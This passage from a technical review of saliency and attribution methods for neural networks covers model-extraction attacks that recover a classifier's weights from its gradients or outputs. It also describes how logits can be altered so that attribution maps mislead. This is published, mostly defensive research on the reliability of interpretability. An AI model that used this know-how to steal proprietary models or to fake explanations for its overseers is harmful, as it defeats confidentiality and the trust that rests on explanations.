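| Gradient | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| LRP, positive-only rule | (4/3, 2/3) | (0, 2) |

The gradients also agree at every other input except those on the lines x1 = x2 and x1 = −x2, where the function has a kink and therefore no gradient. Software still returns a value there. For example, at (1, 1), a program that sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0 returns (1, 1) for A and (0, 2) for B. A randomly chosen input almost never lies on either line.

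Sundararajan and colleagues want invariance because they define attribution as dividing credit for the output among the inputs, without reference to how the network works. They add that a network often has more parameters than its function needs, so training may arrive at different weights for the same function depending on the random starting values. They consider it undesirable for the map to depend on those values. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), the scores of a method without invariance "may carry information about implementation aspects such as architecture", which could be useful to someone who wants to learn about the architecture.

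Guided backpropagation and positive-only LRP do give A and B different maps, because both methods discard A's negative path, and B has no active negative path at (2, 1). But a map can depend on a network's internal structure without describing it. Guided backpropagation also returns (1, 1) for a network that only adds x1 and x2, so someone who saw only this map could not tell that A has two hidden units with opposing effects.

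The proportional rule of LRP gives A and B the same map, but Sundararajan and colleagues found two networks that compute the same function and get different maps from it. One computes ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)), and the other computes ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)). Their inner parts differ only when x1 is below 1, where both networks output zero. At (3, 1) both output 1, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline give (1.5, −0.5) for both. The proportional rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first and (2, −1) for the second. It leaves the constant −1 out of its sums, so the result depends on where the constant enters the network. If the constant received its own share of the relevance, both maps would be (3, −1), the same as gradient × input.

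### Recovering a two-layer network

Gradients can still reveal a great deal about the weights if someone may ask for as many as they like. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, imagine a company that keeps its model secret but offers customers saliency maps of its decisions. If the model is just a weighted sum, a single map gives it away. They prove a similar result for networks with one layer of h hidden units, which they call two-layer networks:

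f(x) = Σ_i w_i ReLU(a_i · x)

Here a_i is the vector of weights into hidden unit i, and w_i is the weight from that unit to the output. The gradient at x is the sum of the vectors w_i a_i over the units that are on. It changes only when a unit switches on or off, so the input space divides into cells, each with a single gradient.

The algorithm first draws a random line through the input space and compares the gradients at the ends and midpoint of a long segment. If the gradients at the left end and the midpoint differ, some unit switches between them, and the search continues in that half. Otherwise it continues in the other half. Once the remaining stretch is very short, it almost certainly contains only one switch. Every other unit contributes equally on both sides, so subtracting one gradient from the other leaves w_i a_i or its negative. The algorithm then repeats the search further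 along the line until it has found all h units.

In network A, the gradient is (0, 2) at (2, 1) and (1, 1) at (1, 2). Only the second hidden unit switches between these points, so the difference, (1, −1), is that unit's weight vector up to sign. The sign remains unknown because the subtraction does not determine at which of the two points the unit was active. Between (2, −1) and (1, −2), the gradient changes from (0, 2) to (−1, 1), which gives the first unit's weight vector, (1, 1), again up to sign.

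In the remaining step, the algorithm finds the signs, for which it also needs values of the function. It takes h points from a single cell, together with their negatives, and solves 2h linear equations. For network A, it can use (2, 1) and (3, 1), which share a cell. At these points, x1 + x2 is 3 and 4, x1 − x2 is 1 and 2, and the output is 2 both times. If s1 and s2 are the signs of the two units, then 3·s1 + s2 = 2 and 4·s1 + 2·s2 = 2, so s1 = 1 and s2 = −1. The output is zero at (−2, −1) and (−3, −1), which rules out the mirror-image units. The result is ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), which is network A.

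The number of queries grows as h log h and does not depend on the number of inputs, d. This is close to the minimum, because the network has h(d + 1) parameters and each gradient contains only d numbers. An algorithm that uses only the network's outputs needs about d times as many queries.

Milli and colleagues assume that the weight vectors a_i have length one, that no two are parallel, and that all are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. Rescaling the weights satisfies the first assumption, and merging units satisfies the second. The third limits which networks the result covers, because it allows no more hidden units than inputs. The formula also has no biases and no direct connection from input to output.

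Network A meets these conditions once its weights are rescaled. Network B does not, because of its direct term, 2·x2. Rewriting that term as 2·ReLU(x2) − 2·ReLU(−x2) would remove it but give B four hidden units with only two inputs, and four vectors in a plane are never independent. If the company's secret model were network B, every query would return the same answer as for A, and the algorithm would produce A. The algorithm recovers the weights only because the assumptions leave one network that fits the gradients, apart from the order of the units and the scale of their weights.

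### Copying trained classifiers

The theorem doesn't cover the classifiers that people commonly use, so Milli and colleagues tried a simpler approach on those. They trained a new network to match both the outputs and the gradients of an existing one, and compared it with a copy trained on the outputs alone. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the copy of a convolutional network reached 95 per cent accuracy after 10 gradient queries, while the copy trained on outputs alone needed 1,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, copying the same kind of network took 100 gradient queries instead of 10,000 output queries. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, using gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold.

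These factors compare query counts, but a gradient query returns far more numbers than an output query. An MNIST gradient has 784 entries, so 10 gradients contain at least 7,840 numbers, while 1,000 output queries return 10,000 numbers if each returns all ten class probabilities. Gradients on MNIST may therefore not have been much more informative per number than outputs.

Gradients helped most when the queries were random noise instead of real images. Ten such gradient queries produced a copy of the MNIST convolutional network with 84 per cent accuracy, while 10,000 output queries produced one with only 71 per cent. For the CIFAR-10 version, the figures were 50 per cent and 11 per cent, the latter hardly better than guessing. SmoothGrad maps, which average gradients over noisy copies of an input, worked nearly as well as raw gradients for copying the model.

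Milli and colleagues measured only how accurately each copy classified new images. They did not compare the copies' weights with the original's, and some copies had a different architecture. For example, a two-layer network learned to imitate a one-layer network with about a hundredth of the queries it needed without gradients. The experiments therefore show that a network's function can be learned efficiently from its gradients, but not whether the copies worked the same way internally.

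### Deeper networks

In 1994 Charles Fefferman proved that, for certain networks with smooth S-shaped units, the function a network computes determines the network, up to trivial changes that leave the function the same. ReLU networks allow two such changes: reordering the units in a layer, and multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number while dividing its outgoing weights by the same number.

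Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, showed how to recover deep ReLU networks up to these two changes. Their method uses only the network's outputs to find where the gradient jumps. Each hidden unit has a boundary, the set of inputs at which it switches on or off. For a unit in the first layer, the boundary is flat, and its equation gives the unit's weights up to scale and sign. For a unit in a later layer, the boundary bends wherever it crosses the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer, because the earlier unit's signal starts or stops there. The amount of bending reveals the weight between the two units, so the method can work through the network layer by layer.

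The proof excludes a vanishingly small set of networks and requires the boundaries of any two connected units to cross. Some networks fail this requirement. If a unit is always off when the unit that feeds it is on, a small change to the weight between them never affects the output, so neither outputs nor gradients can reveal that weight. In experiments, Rolnick and Körding very accurately recovered the first layer of networks with two or more hidden layers and the second layer of networks with two hidden layers.

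Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, removed the requirement that the weight vectors be independent. For networks with one hidden layer, their algorithm works with any number of units, under mild conditions that almost all networks meet. It can do this because it does not determine the signs. A unit with the wrong sign differs from the right one only by a weighted sum of the inputs, so the algorithm corrects all such errors together by adding a single weighted sum at the end. The same identity turns A into B. The reconstruction therefore reproduces the function exactly but may have B's hidden units where the original had A's.

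Depth has been the main practical obstacle. If only two units in an early layer are on for some input, the later layers vary in at most two directions near it, and an attacker cannot separate the weights from three active units. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) found that this problem left the standard method able to use only about 6 per cent of the switching points it found for the fourth layer of one small network. Combining the partial solutions from several points raised this to at least 90 per cent.

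With this and other improvements, Liu and colleagues recovered an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of eight units each, using only its raw outputs. They obtained 99.68 per cent of the weights that can affect the output within the range of inputs they searched. That figure slightly overstates the method's performance, because about 93 per cent of the network's weights are in the first layer. In the last four hidden layers, recovery ranged from 85 to 93 per cent. About 100 other weights had no effect on any output in the range, so no gradient taken there could reveal them. The method also failed to recover a few weights that did affect the output, even with twice as many switching points. With 16 units per layer, the attack stopped at the seventh layer.

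The attack needed about 300 million outputs of the eight-unit network, computed to 64-bit precision, and advance knowledge of its architecture. Direct access to gradients would greatly reduce the number of queries but may not solve the problem of recovering units in deep layers. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, gave their search the target's gradients, hidden values and parameters. In their largest test network, they still recovered none of the ReLU units in the deepest hidden layer. They recovered 51 to 57 units there when they used leaky ReLU, which lets a fraction of each negative value through. This may be because a leaky unit never blocks the signal completely.

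### Adding the same function to every logit

All these results concern the gradient of a network's raw output. For a classifier the raw outputs are logits, and predictions depend only on the differences between them. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this makes the gradient of a single logit almost meaningless on its own. Take any function g(x) and add it to the logit of every class. In the softmax formula, a factor of exp(g) then appears above and below the line and cancels:

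exp(S_c + g) / Σ_k exp(S_k + g) = exp(g) exp(S_c) / (exp(g) Σ_k exp(S_k)) = P_c

Every probability stays the same for every input. But the gradient of the logit changes:

∇(S_c + g) = ∇S_c + ∇g

Since g is arbitrary, so is the new map. Suppose network A computes the logit for "dog", and the logit for "cat" is always 0. At (2, 1) the dog's logit is 2, its probability is about 88 per cent and its gradient map is (0, 2). Adding 5·x1 to both logits makes them 12 and 10. The probability stays the same, but the map changes to (5, 2), so x1 goes from irrelevant to most important in the map.

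This is consistent with implementation invariance, because the original and altered classifiers compute different logits, even though their probabilities are the same. People who use a map to explain a classifier's decision usually want to explain the probabilities, and a map of the logit gradients can be entirely wrong for that purpose.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, made such a change to VGG19, a standard image classifier. They summed the hidden values in the top left cell of the last pooling layer over all channels, multiplied the total by 10 and added the result to every logit. Grad-CAM maps of the logits then highlighted the top left corner of the picture, whether the class was "soccer ball", "maze" or a breed of dog. Maps of the probabilities did not change. Further training would not remove the added connection, because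 the training error depends only on the probabilities, which the connection does not affect.

The algebra also suggests two remedies. One is to explain the difference between two logits, S_c − S_k, from which g drops out. The other, which Lerma and Lucas favour, is to explain the probability:

∇P_c = P_c (∇S_c − Σ_k P_k ∇S_k)

The added term ∇g cancels here because the probabilities sum to one. With two classes, the result is the map of the logit difference multiplied by P(1 − P). In the dog example, this gives about (0, 0.21), with or without the 5·x1. But the factor P(1 − P) is almost zero when the classifier is nearly certain. Srinivas and Fleuret similarly warn that noise can easily swamp gradients of the training loss when predictions are very confident.

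They also describe a weakness that neither remedy fixes. Adding a rapid ripple, ε sin(mx), to the loss changes its value by at most ε but can change its slope by up to mε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001 while the slope changes by up to 10. Two models can therefore make nearly identical predictions everywhere and have very different gradient maps. Implementation invariance does not prevent this, because it applies only to networks whose outputs are exactly equal for every input.

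### The density hypothesis

If training places no constraint on the function g, ordinary logit maps could look like anything. In practice they often follow the outlines of objects. Srinivas and Fleuret propose an explanation that has little to do with how the classifier decides. One can read the exponential of a logit, up to a constant, as the probability density that the network implicitly assigns to an image among all images of that class. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule turns these densities back into the usual softmax probabilities, and the gradient of the logit becomes

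∇S_c(x) = ∇ log p(x | c)

On this reading, a gradient map shows how to alter the image to make it more typical of its class. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the maps look sensible because the network's implicit density happens to resemble the real distribution of images.

They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an 18-layer ResNet. They trained one version with an added term, score matching, that pulled the implicit density towards the data, and another with a term that pushed it away. A third version had a term that penalised large gradients without targeting the density. To check that the terms worked, they started from random pictures, changed them step by step to raise the logit of a class, and used a separate classifier to identify the results.

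| Version of the network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Generated pictures identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Density pulled towards the data | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Density pushed away from the data | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Large gradients penalised | 76.6% | 80.1% |

As the hypothesis predicts, the maps followed the objects more clearly in the score-matched network and were noisiest in the network whose density had moved away from the data. Srinivas and Fleuret also set the pixels with the lowest saliency scores to the image's average colour and measured how much accuracy remained. The score-matched and gradient-penalised networks kept the most accuracy, and the network pushed away from the data kept the least.

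A further test used the maps from all four networks to choose which pixels to replace in the input to the standard network. The gradients of the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks identified its unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did. Maps that predict another network's behaviour better than that network's own maps probably do so because they show something about the photographs, such as where the object is, and not because they describe a network's internal workings.

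The experiment supports the hypothesis but does not establish it. Penalizing large gradients produced maps about as good as those from score matching, so smoother gradients may be enough to improve the maps, regardless of density alignment. Srinivas and Fleuret call density alignment a possible cause and cannot explain why ordinary training would produce it. They advise avoiding maps based on logit gradients or, failing that, using them only with networks trained with score matching or the gradient penalty.

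### One map and many

For a network with two hidden layers, the gradients of all the outputs within one cell form the product

J = W3 D2 W2 D1 W1

The matrices W1, W2 and W3 contain the weights of successive layers, and D1 and D2 keep the units that are on and set the others to zero. A gradient map is one row of J. Many different sets of weights have the same product, just as 12 is both 3 × 4 and 2 × 6. The MNIST network that Liu and colleagues attacked has 6,728 weights and one map supplies only 784 numbers, so even a perfectly accurate map leaves most of the weights undetermined.

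Comparing the maps from two neighbouring cells reveals information that neither map contains alone. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a single hidden unit switches, at any depth, J changes by c rᵀ, a column of numbers times a row. In an image classifier, the maps for "dog", "cat" and every other class therefore change by multiples of the same picture, r. This picture is the unit's list of weights if the unit is in the first layer, and otherwise the gradient of the unit's input sum, which is a saliency map of the hidden unit. The column c shows how strongly the unit affects each class, and for a unit in the last hidden layer it consists of the unit's outgoing weights. Abad and colleagues use the agreement between classes to reduce rounding errors, which helps most when the network computes with 32-bit numbers.

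People who look at saliency maps rarely have pairs like these. Two ordinary photographs usually lie in cells that differ in many units, so subtracting their maps mixes the effects of all of them. Many maps also discard the gradient's signs. Between (2, −1) and (1, −2), network A's gradient changes from (0, 2) to (−1, 1), and the difference gives the first hidden unit's weights, (1, 1). A map that plots only magnitudes changes from (0, 2) to (1, 1), and the difference gives the other hidden unit's weights, (1, −1), up to sign.

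## Mathematical results on what maps leave out

The positive-only rule of LRP discards negative contributions at every layer, whereas plotting the magnitude of a gradient discards its signs only once, at the end of the calculation. Sixt and colleagues explain that the rule's losses accumulate across layers, so its maps hardly depend on the later layers, even the one that determines the class.

### Relevance without negative values

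The positive-only rule passes relevance down one layer by multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix. Each column of the matrix holds the shares that one upper unit gives to the units below it. The shares are never negative and add up to one. Suppose a network has two units in every layer and the matrix is always

M = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] / 3

To explain "dog", the calculation starts from (1, 0) at the top. To explain "cat", it starts from (0, 1).

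| Layers passed | Relevance for "dog" | Relevance for "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.667, 0.333) | (0.333, 0.667) |
| 2 | (0.556, 0.444) | (0.444, 0.556) |
| 5 | (0.502, 0.498) | (0.498, 0.502) |

Each layer shrinks the difference between the two numbers to a third. After five layers, the maps for "dog" and "cat" are almost the same, although they started with nothing in common. A matrix that sends every starting list in the same direction has rank one, and the product of the five matrices is already close to rank one.

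Sixt and colleagues proved that the product also tends to a rank-one matrix when the matrices differ from layer to layer, provided they approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. Geometrically, multiplying by a non-negative matrix replaces the columns with mixtures of them, so the new columns lie inside the cone that the old ones span, and the cone narrows at each step. Non-negative columns are at right angles only if the two upper units share no input. This happens in convolutional layers whose filters cover a single position, where relevance from different parts of the image never mixes. Larger, overlapping filters do mix it, but more slowly than dense layers, in which every unit connects to every unit below.

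The theorem describes an infinite chain of layers, so only experiments can show how closely a real network follows it. Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random non-negative matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights. After seven steps, the columns differed only by rounding error. They then tested trained versions of VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a deeper classifier with residual connections, on 200 photographs. For each photograph, they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical maps. The methods that converge scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

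A further test replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two random lists of numbers and passed both down through the network. Under nearly every modified rule, the two results pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. Even in a six-layer network, the median cosine similarity under the positive-only rule was within a millionth of 1.

Matrices with negative entries can avoid this convergence, but not all of them do. The matrix [[1, −1], [1, 1]] turns every list by 45 degrees, so the lists for "dog" and "cat" stay at right angles after any number of layers. But five applications of [[2, −1], [−1, 2]] / 3 give (0.502, −0.498) and (−0.498, 0.502), which are nearly the same picture with the signs reversed. Sixt and colleagues also found convergence under a common LRP setting that counts positive contributions double and subtracts negative ones once.

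DeepLIFT, which compares each hidden unit's value with its value for a reference input, did not converge in any of these tests. It keeps separate totals of positive and negative relevance, and a negative weight moves relevance from one total to the other. When Sixt and colleagues blocked these transfers, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that the transfers preserve the information. The proportional rule of LRP also does not converge, since in these networks it is equivalent to gradient × input.

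Ignoring negative contributions can also give credit to an input that has no effect on the output. In the network f(x) = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(x1), the x1 terms cancel. At (2, 1) the output is 1 and the positive contributions are 2 from x1 and 1 from x2. The positive-only rule therefore gives x1 a score of 2/3 and x2 a score of 1/3. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists this as a general weakness of some LRP rules.

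LRP's developers justify the positive-only rule by Deep Taylor Decomposition, which approximates the function at each step by a straight line from a nearby "root" point. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) points out that in a ReLU network the root and the input must lie in the same linear region. Otherwise the gradient at the root may be quite different from the gradient at the input, and the approximation error has no upper limit.

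### Guided backpropagation redraws the photograph

Guided backpropagation also deletes negative signals, but its maps lose information about the class in a different way. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that, for a network with one convolutional layer and random weights, the map approximates the input image regardless of which class the user asks about.

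A random filter activates on an image patch only if the two are at least slightly alike. Guided backpropagation adds up the active filters with positive weights. The parts of the filters unrelated to the patch cancel out, so the sum approximates the patch. Repeating this across all patches reconstructs the image. The ordinary gradient uses both positive and negative weights, so its sum is only noise. The approximation improves with more filters, and roughly a thousand give a close match for colour patches of 3 × 3 pixels.

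Unlike random filters, trained filters in the first layer mostly respond to edges, so flat patches such as sky produce no signal and the map redraws only part of the picture. In a trained VGG-16, Nie and colleagues compared maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 photographs. The guided backpropagation maps differed much less between classes than the gradient maps. The researchers also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

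The mathematical argument is weaker for trained networks than for random ones. Nie and colleagues observed that the weights into two units of VGG-16's first dense layer have nearly the same histogram, and inferred that the units have nearly the same map. But two units can have the same histogram and still have high weights on different features, so for trained networks the experiments are better evidence than the derivation. The experiments also show that the map gives some information about the early layers, since it shows which patches the convolutional filters let through, but it doesn't show how the network reaches its decision.

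### Replies from LRP's developers

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue against discarding a method on the grounds that its maps change little when a network's later layers are randomized. In each of 1,000 photographs, they blurred the 30 regions that each method scored highest and measured how far the prediction fell. Blurring the regions chosen by LRP, which several of these researchers helped develop, or by guided backpropagation lowered the prediction substantially more than blurring those chosen by the gradient, gradient × input or integrated gradients.

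This result is compatible with the convergence theorem. Sixt and colleagues note that most photographs in the usual test collections show one kind of object. A map that ignores the class can therefore still highlight the object, and blurring the object makes the prediction worse.

Binder and colleagues also argue that some similarity between maps is correct. If the early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, so every faithful map should give the lake a low score. The same reasoning can explain why some regions stay dark in the maps for two different classes, but it cannot explain maps for "dog" and "cat" that match almost perfectly in a photograph containing both animals.

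Scenes with several objects are a harder test. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes and a network that answers questions about them, such as what colour a particular object is. For questions about one object, LRP put 85 per cent of its relevance on that object, compared with 71 for integrated gradients, 58 for guided backpropagation and 49 for the gradient. The best-scoring version of LRP used the positive-only rule in every hidden layer, the setting that Sixt and colleagues criticise most.

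The network's design may explain this success. It combines the question with pairs of positions in the picture, processes each pair separately and only then adds up the results. Relevance from different pairs therefore cannot mix in those layers, a case the theorem excludes. The test also checks only whether relevance falls on the right object. A method could pass by producing the same map for "red" and "blue", as long as the map highlighted that object. The researchers also chose the best settings for each method using these same objects, which favors methods with many settings.

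LRP users now often apply the proportional rule in dense layers and a rule that favours positive contributions in convolutional layers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that such combinations match a model's behaviour better than any single rule. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), such a combination performed well on grids of photographs from different classes, where the map for a class should highlight the matching photograph.

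Sixt and colleagues found that a combination only partly solves the problem. In VGG-16, the dense layers could brighten or darken whole areas of the map according to the class, but the fine detail within each area stayed the same. The changes in brightness would be enough to pick out the right photograph in a grid. In ResNet-50, which has only one dense layer, the maps still converged.

### The same score for opposite behaviour

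Integrated gradients avoid rank-one convergence because they average true gradients. But their scores describe the whole path from the baseline to the input, which is a weakness because people often use them to predict what would happen near the input.

For a model f with a single input, completeness fixes the attribution score at f(1) − f(0) when the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. The function f(t) = t therefore gets a score of 1. So does a function that starts at 0, rises with slope 2 to 1.5 at t = 0.75, then falls with slope −2, passing through 1 at t = 1. Yet raising the input slightly above 1 increases the output of the first function and decreases the output of the second.

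Two functions can also get different scores even though they are identical near the input. At t = 1, f(t) = t gets a score of 1 − 0 = 1, while a function that equals t above 0.5 but starts from 10 at t = 0 gets 1 − 10 = −9.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) turned this into a general theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input gets the score it would get on its own. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. SHAP scores an input by averaging the change in output when that input joins each possible subset of the others.

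In the theorem, a user looks at a score and decides which of two behaviours the model has within a distance δ of the input, such as rising or falling. Specificity is the chance of correctly accepting a rising model, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly detecting a falling one, each measured on the least favourable model. For any decision rule based on the scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

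Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no one using only the attribution scores can guarantee to do better than a coin toss, which is right half the time whichever of two behaviours a model has near the input. They start with any two such behaviours and extend each with straight lines further out, choosing the lines so that both models get the same score. A rule that sees only the score therefore has to treat both models alike.

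The proof assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood, which is normal, since a black image is far from most photographs. It also assumes that the set of possible models includes the ones with the added straight lines. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent these models, but training may rarely produce them, so the theorem on its own is about the worst case.

Bilodeau and colleagues also consider models of the form a·tⁿ − t, where a comes from a normal distribution, and conclude that at t = 1 the score and the slope have opposite signs in 25 to 50 per cent of models. As stated, the result omits a necessary condition. It holds if the baseline values average zero, but with n = 2 and a single baseline of 0.9, the signs disagree in only about 1 per cent of cases. The baseline therefore strongly affects how often a score misleads, even for these simple models.

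Their experiments used five tabular data sets and three image data sets. For each data set, they trained ten networks and took 20 test examples. They varied one input at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded whether raising or lowering it gave the higher output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients scores predicted these results little better than chance in almost every case. On some of the tabular data sets, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs near the input) did much better. On images, every method was close to chance.

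These networks were trained in the ordinary way, so the problem is not limited to specially constructed models. But the image experiments tested single pixels, and people usually read a map by its bright regions, which may be more reliable than single pixels.

The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient when the change is infinitesimal, because the gradient is not complete and uses no baseline. At any smooth point of a given model, the gradient correctly predicts the effect of a small enough step. The two functions that both scored 1 have gradients of 1 and −2. How small the step must be depends on the model and cannot be read from the map. The gradient of −2 correctly predicts that lowering t slightly from 1 will raise the output. But the output rises only until t reaches 0.75, and at t = 0 it is lower than it was at t = 1.

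Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define exactly what they want to know and then query the model directly. Suppose a user wants to know whether a ten-pixel watermark affects a diagnosis. If the output cannot change faster than the pixels do, about 20,000 evaluations give at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting a 1 per cent effect from a 5 per cent change in the pixels, with no false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so a 20-pixel watermark would take roughly 200 million.

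Both the theorem and the advice concern the model's behaviour. If a score cannot distinguish a rising function from a falling one, it cannot identify the hidden units that produce the function either. But the theorem applies to a single map. Someone with maps for many inputs and a fixed baseline could add up the scores in each map and, by completeness, recover the model's output at those inputs, up to a constant.

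### Changing the reference point

A map that uses a baseline can also change when the network's weights, hidden values and outputs all stay the same. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, showed this by adding a constant to every input and adjusting the biases in the first layer to cancel it.

Network A shows the effect. Subtracting 1 from x2 turns the input (2, 1) into (2, 0), and new biases of 1 and −1 compensate:

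f(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2 − 1)

| | Original input (2, 1) | Shifted input (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 |
| Output | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Gradient × input | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 0) |
| LRP, proportional rule | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |

Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 for one network and from −1 to 0 for the other. Gradient and guided backpropagation maps were identical for the two networks. Maps from gradient × input, LRP and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros differed between them. Gradient × input maps differed because full-strength ink has the value 0 in the second encoding and so always scores zero.

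Integrated gradients passed when the baseline was a black image, because the value for black shifted from 0 to −1 along with the digits. They failed again when the constant was a checkerboard pattern, because a uniformly dark baseline does not contain the pattern. The checkerboard appeared in the map even though it had no effect on the prediction.

One can reply that the baseline is also an input and should be shifted in the same way. In the example from network A, the baseline (0, 0) becomes (0, −1), and the integrated gradients are again (0, 2). This answers the objection for integrated gradients, provided the user knows how the data were encoded and which baseline is appropriate. The choice of baseline matters in practice. In the CLEVR-XAI scenes, which have a grey background, integrated gradients put 71 per cent of their relevance on the correct object with a grey baseline and 27 per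 cent with a black one.

### Correlated inputs

When two inputs nearly always rise and fall together, training may produce a network that relies on either or both of them. If x1 and x2 are equal in all the data, the models 2·x1, 2·x2 and x1 + x2 make identical predictions on that data. Their gradient maps are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), and each is correct for its own model.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of inputs can have all three of the following properties when inputs are correlated in this way:

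- it agrees with the importance scores of each model (faithful);
- it is the same for every retrained model (stable);
- it puts one input above the other in every pair (complete, which here has nothing to do with scores adding up).

The four-line proof starts with two retrained models, one that scores x1 above x2 and another that scores x2 above x1. A complete ranking must put x1 and x2 in some order, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable is unfaithful to one of them. The theorem has been verified in the proof-checking language Lean, and its only assumption is that two such models exist.

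That assumption holds easily for some kinds of model. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public data sets and found unstable rankings in 68 per cent. Their main examples are decision-tree models retrained with a new random seed. For neural networks, their result depends on training that lets one input in each correlated group dominate. They argue that ordinary random training will nearly always produce opposite rankings, but they describe one step of that argument as informal.

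The theorem also applies only to importance averaged over a data set, not to the map of a single photograph. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so something similar may well happen to the fine detail of image maps, but the theorem does not prove it.

Unlike rank-one convergence, this instability doesn't mean that the map has lost information about the network. The maps of 2·x1 and 2·x2 differ because the models differ, which changing x1 alone confirms. But it would be a mistake to treat one network's map as a fact about the data, or about every network trained on them. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where two inputs come out equal. The average is stable, but it describes what the training procedure tends to produce, which may not match how any individual network works.

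## Experiments that randomize the network or its labels

A network's weights hold what it has learned. If a saliency map describes that learning, the map should change when someone replaces the weights with random numbers or trains the same network on randomized labels. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues ran both tests on commonly used gradient methods, and some of the maps hardly changed.

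### How the tests work

Adebayo and colleagues randomized weights in two ways. In cascading randomization, they gave the output layer new random weights and redrew the map, then did the same to the next layer down, and so on until every layer had random weights. They also randomized each layer on its own, leaving the others trained, to find out which layers a map depends on.

For photographs, they used Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, which they randomized in 17 blocks. They also trained a small convolutional network and a fully connected one on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. On MNIST, the convolutional network reached 99.2 per cent accuracy and the fully connected one reached 98.7 per cent.

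For the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it fitted more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network can only memorize, and it does no better than guessing on new pictures. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They argue that if someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the maps stayed the same, the maps had never explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

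Adebayo and colleagues used four measures to compare maps. Two are rank correlations, one of the scores and one of their absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two pictures patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges. To calibrate these measures, they compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with pure noise. All four measures were within 0.002 of zero, so a high value means that two maps have something in common.

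### Which maps changed

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests, so the researchers count both methods as passing. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers had random weights. The clearest case is a network that estimates a child's age from a hand X-ray. Its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map of the same architecture with completely random weights. This agrees with the proof by Nie and colleagues that guided backpropagation roughly redraws the input.

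Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the overall verdict suggests. On Inception v3, its SSIM values stayed among the highest, along with those of the two methods that failed. Perhaps coarse, smooth maps get high SSIM values even when they highlight different places.

In the label test, guided backpropagation maps changed visibly. But the maps for the network that had memorized random labels still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and a person could easily have mistaken them for sensible explanations.

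### Integrated gradients and the missing signs

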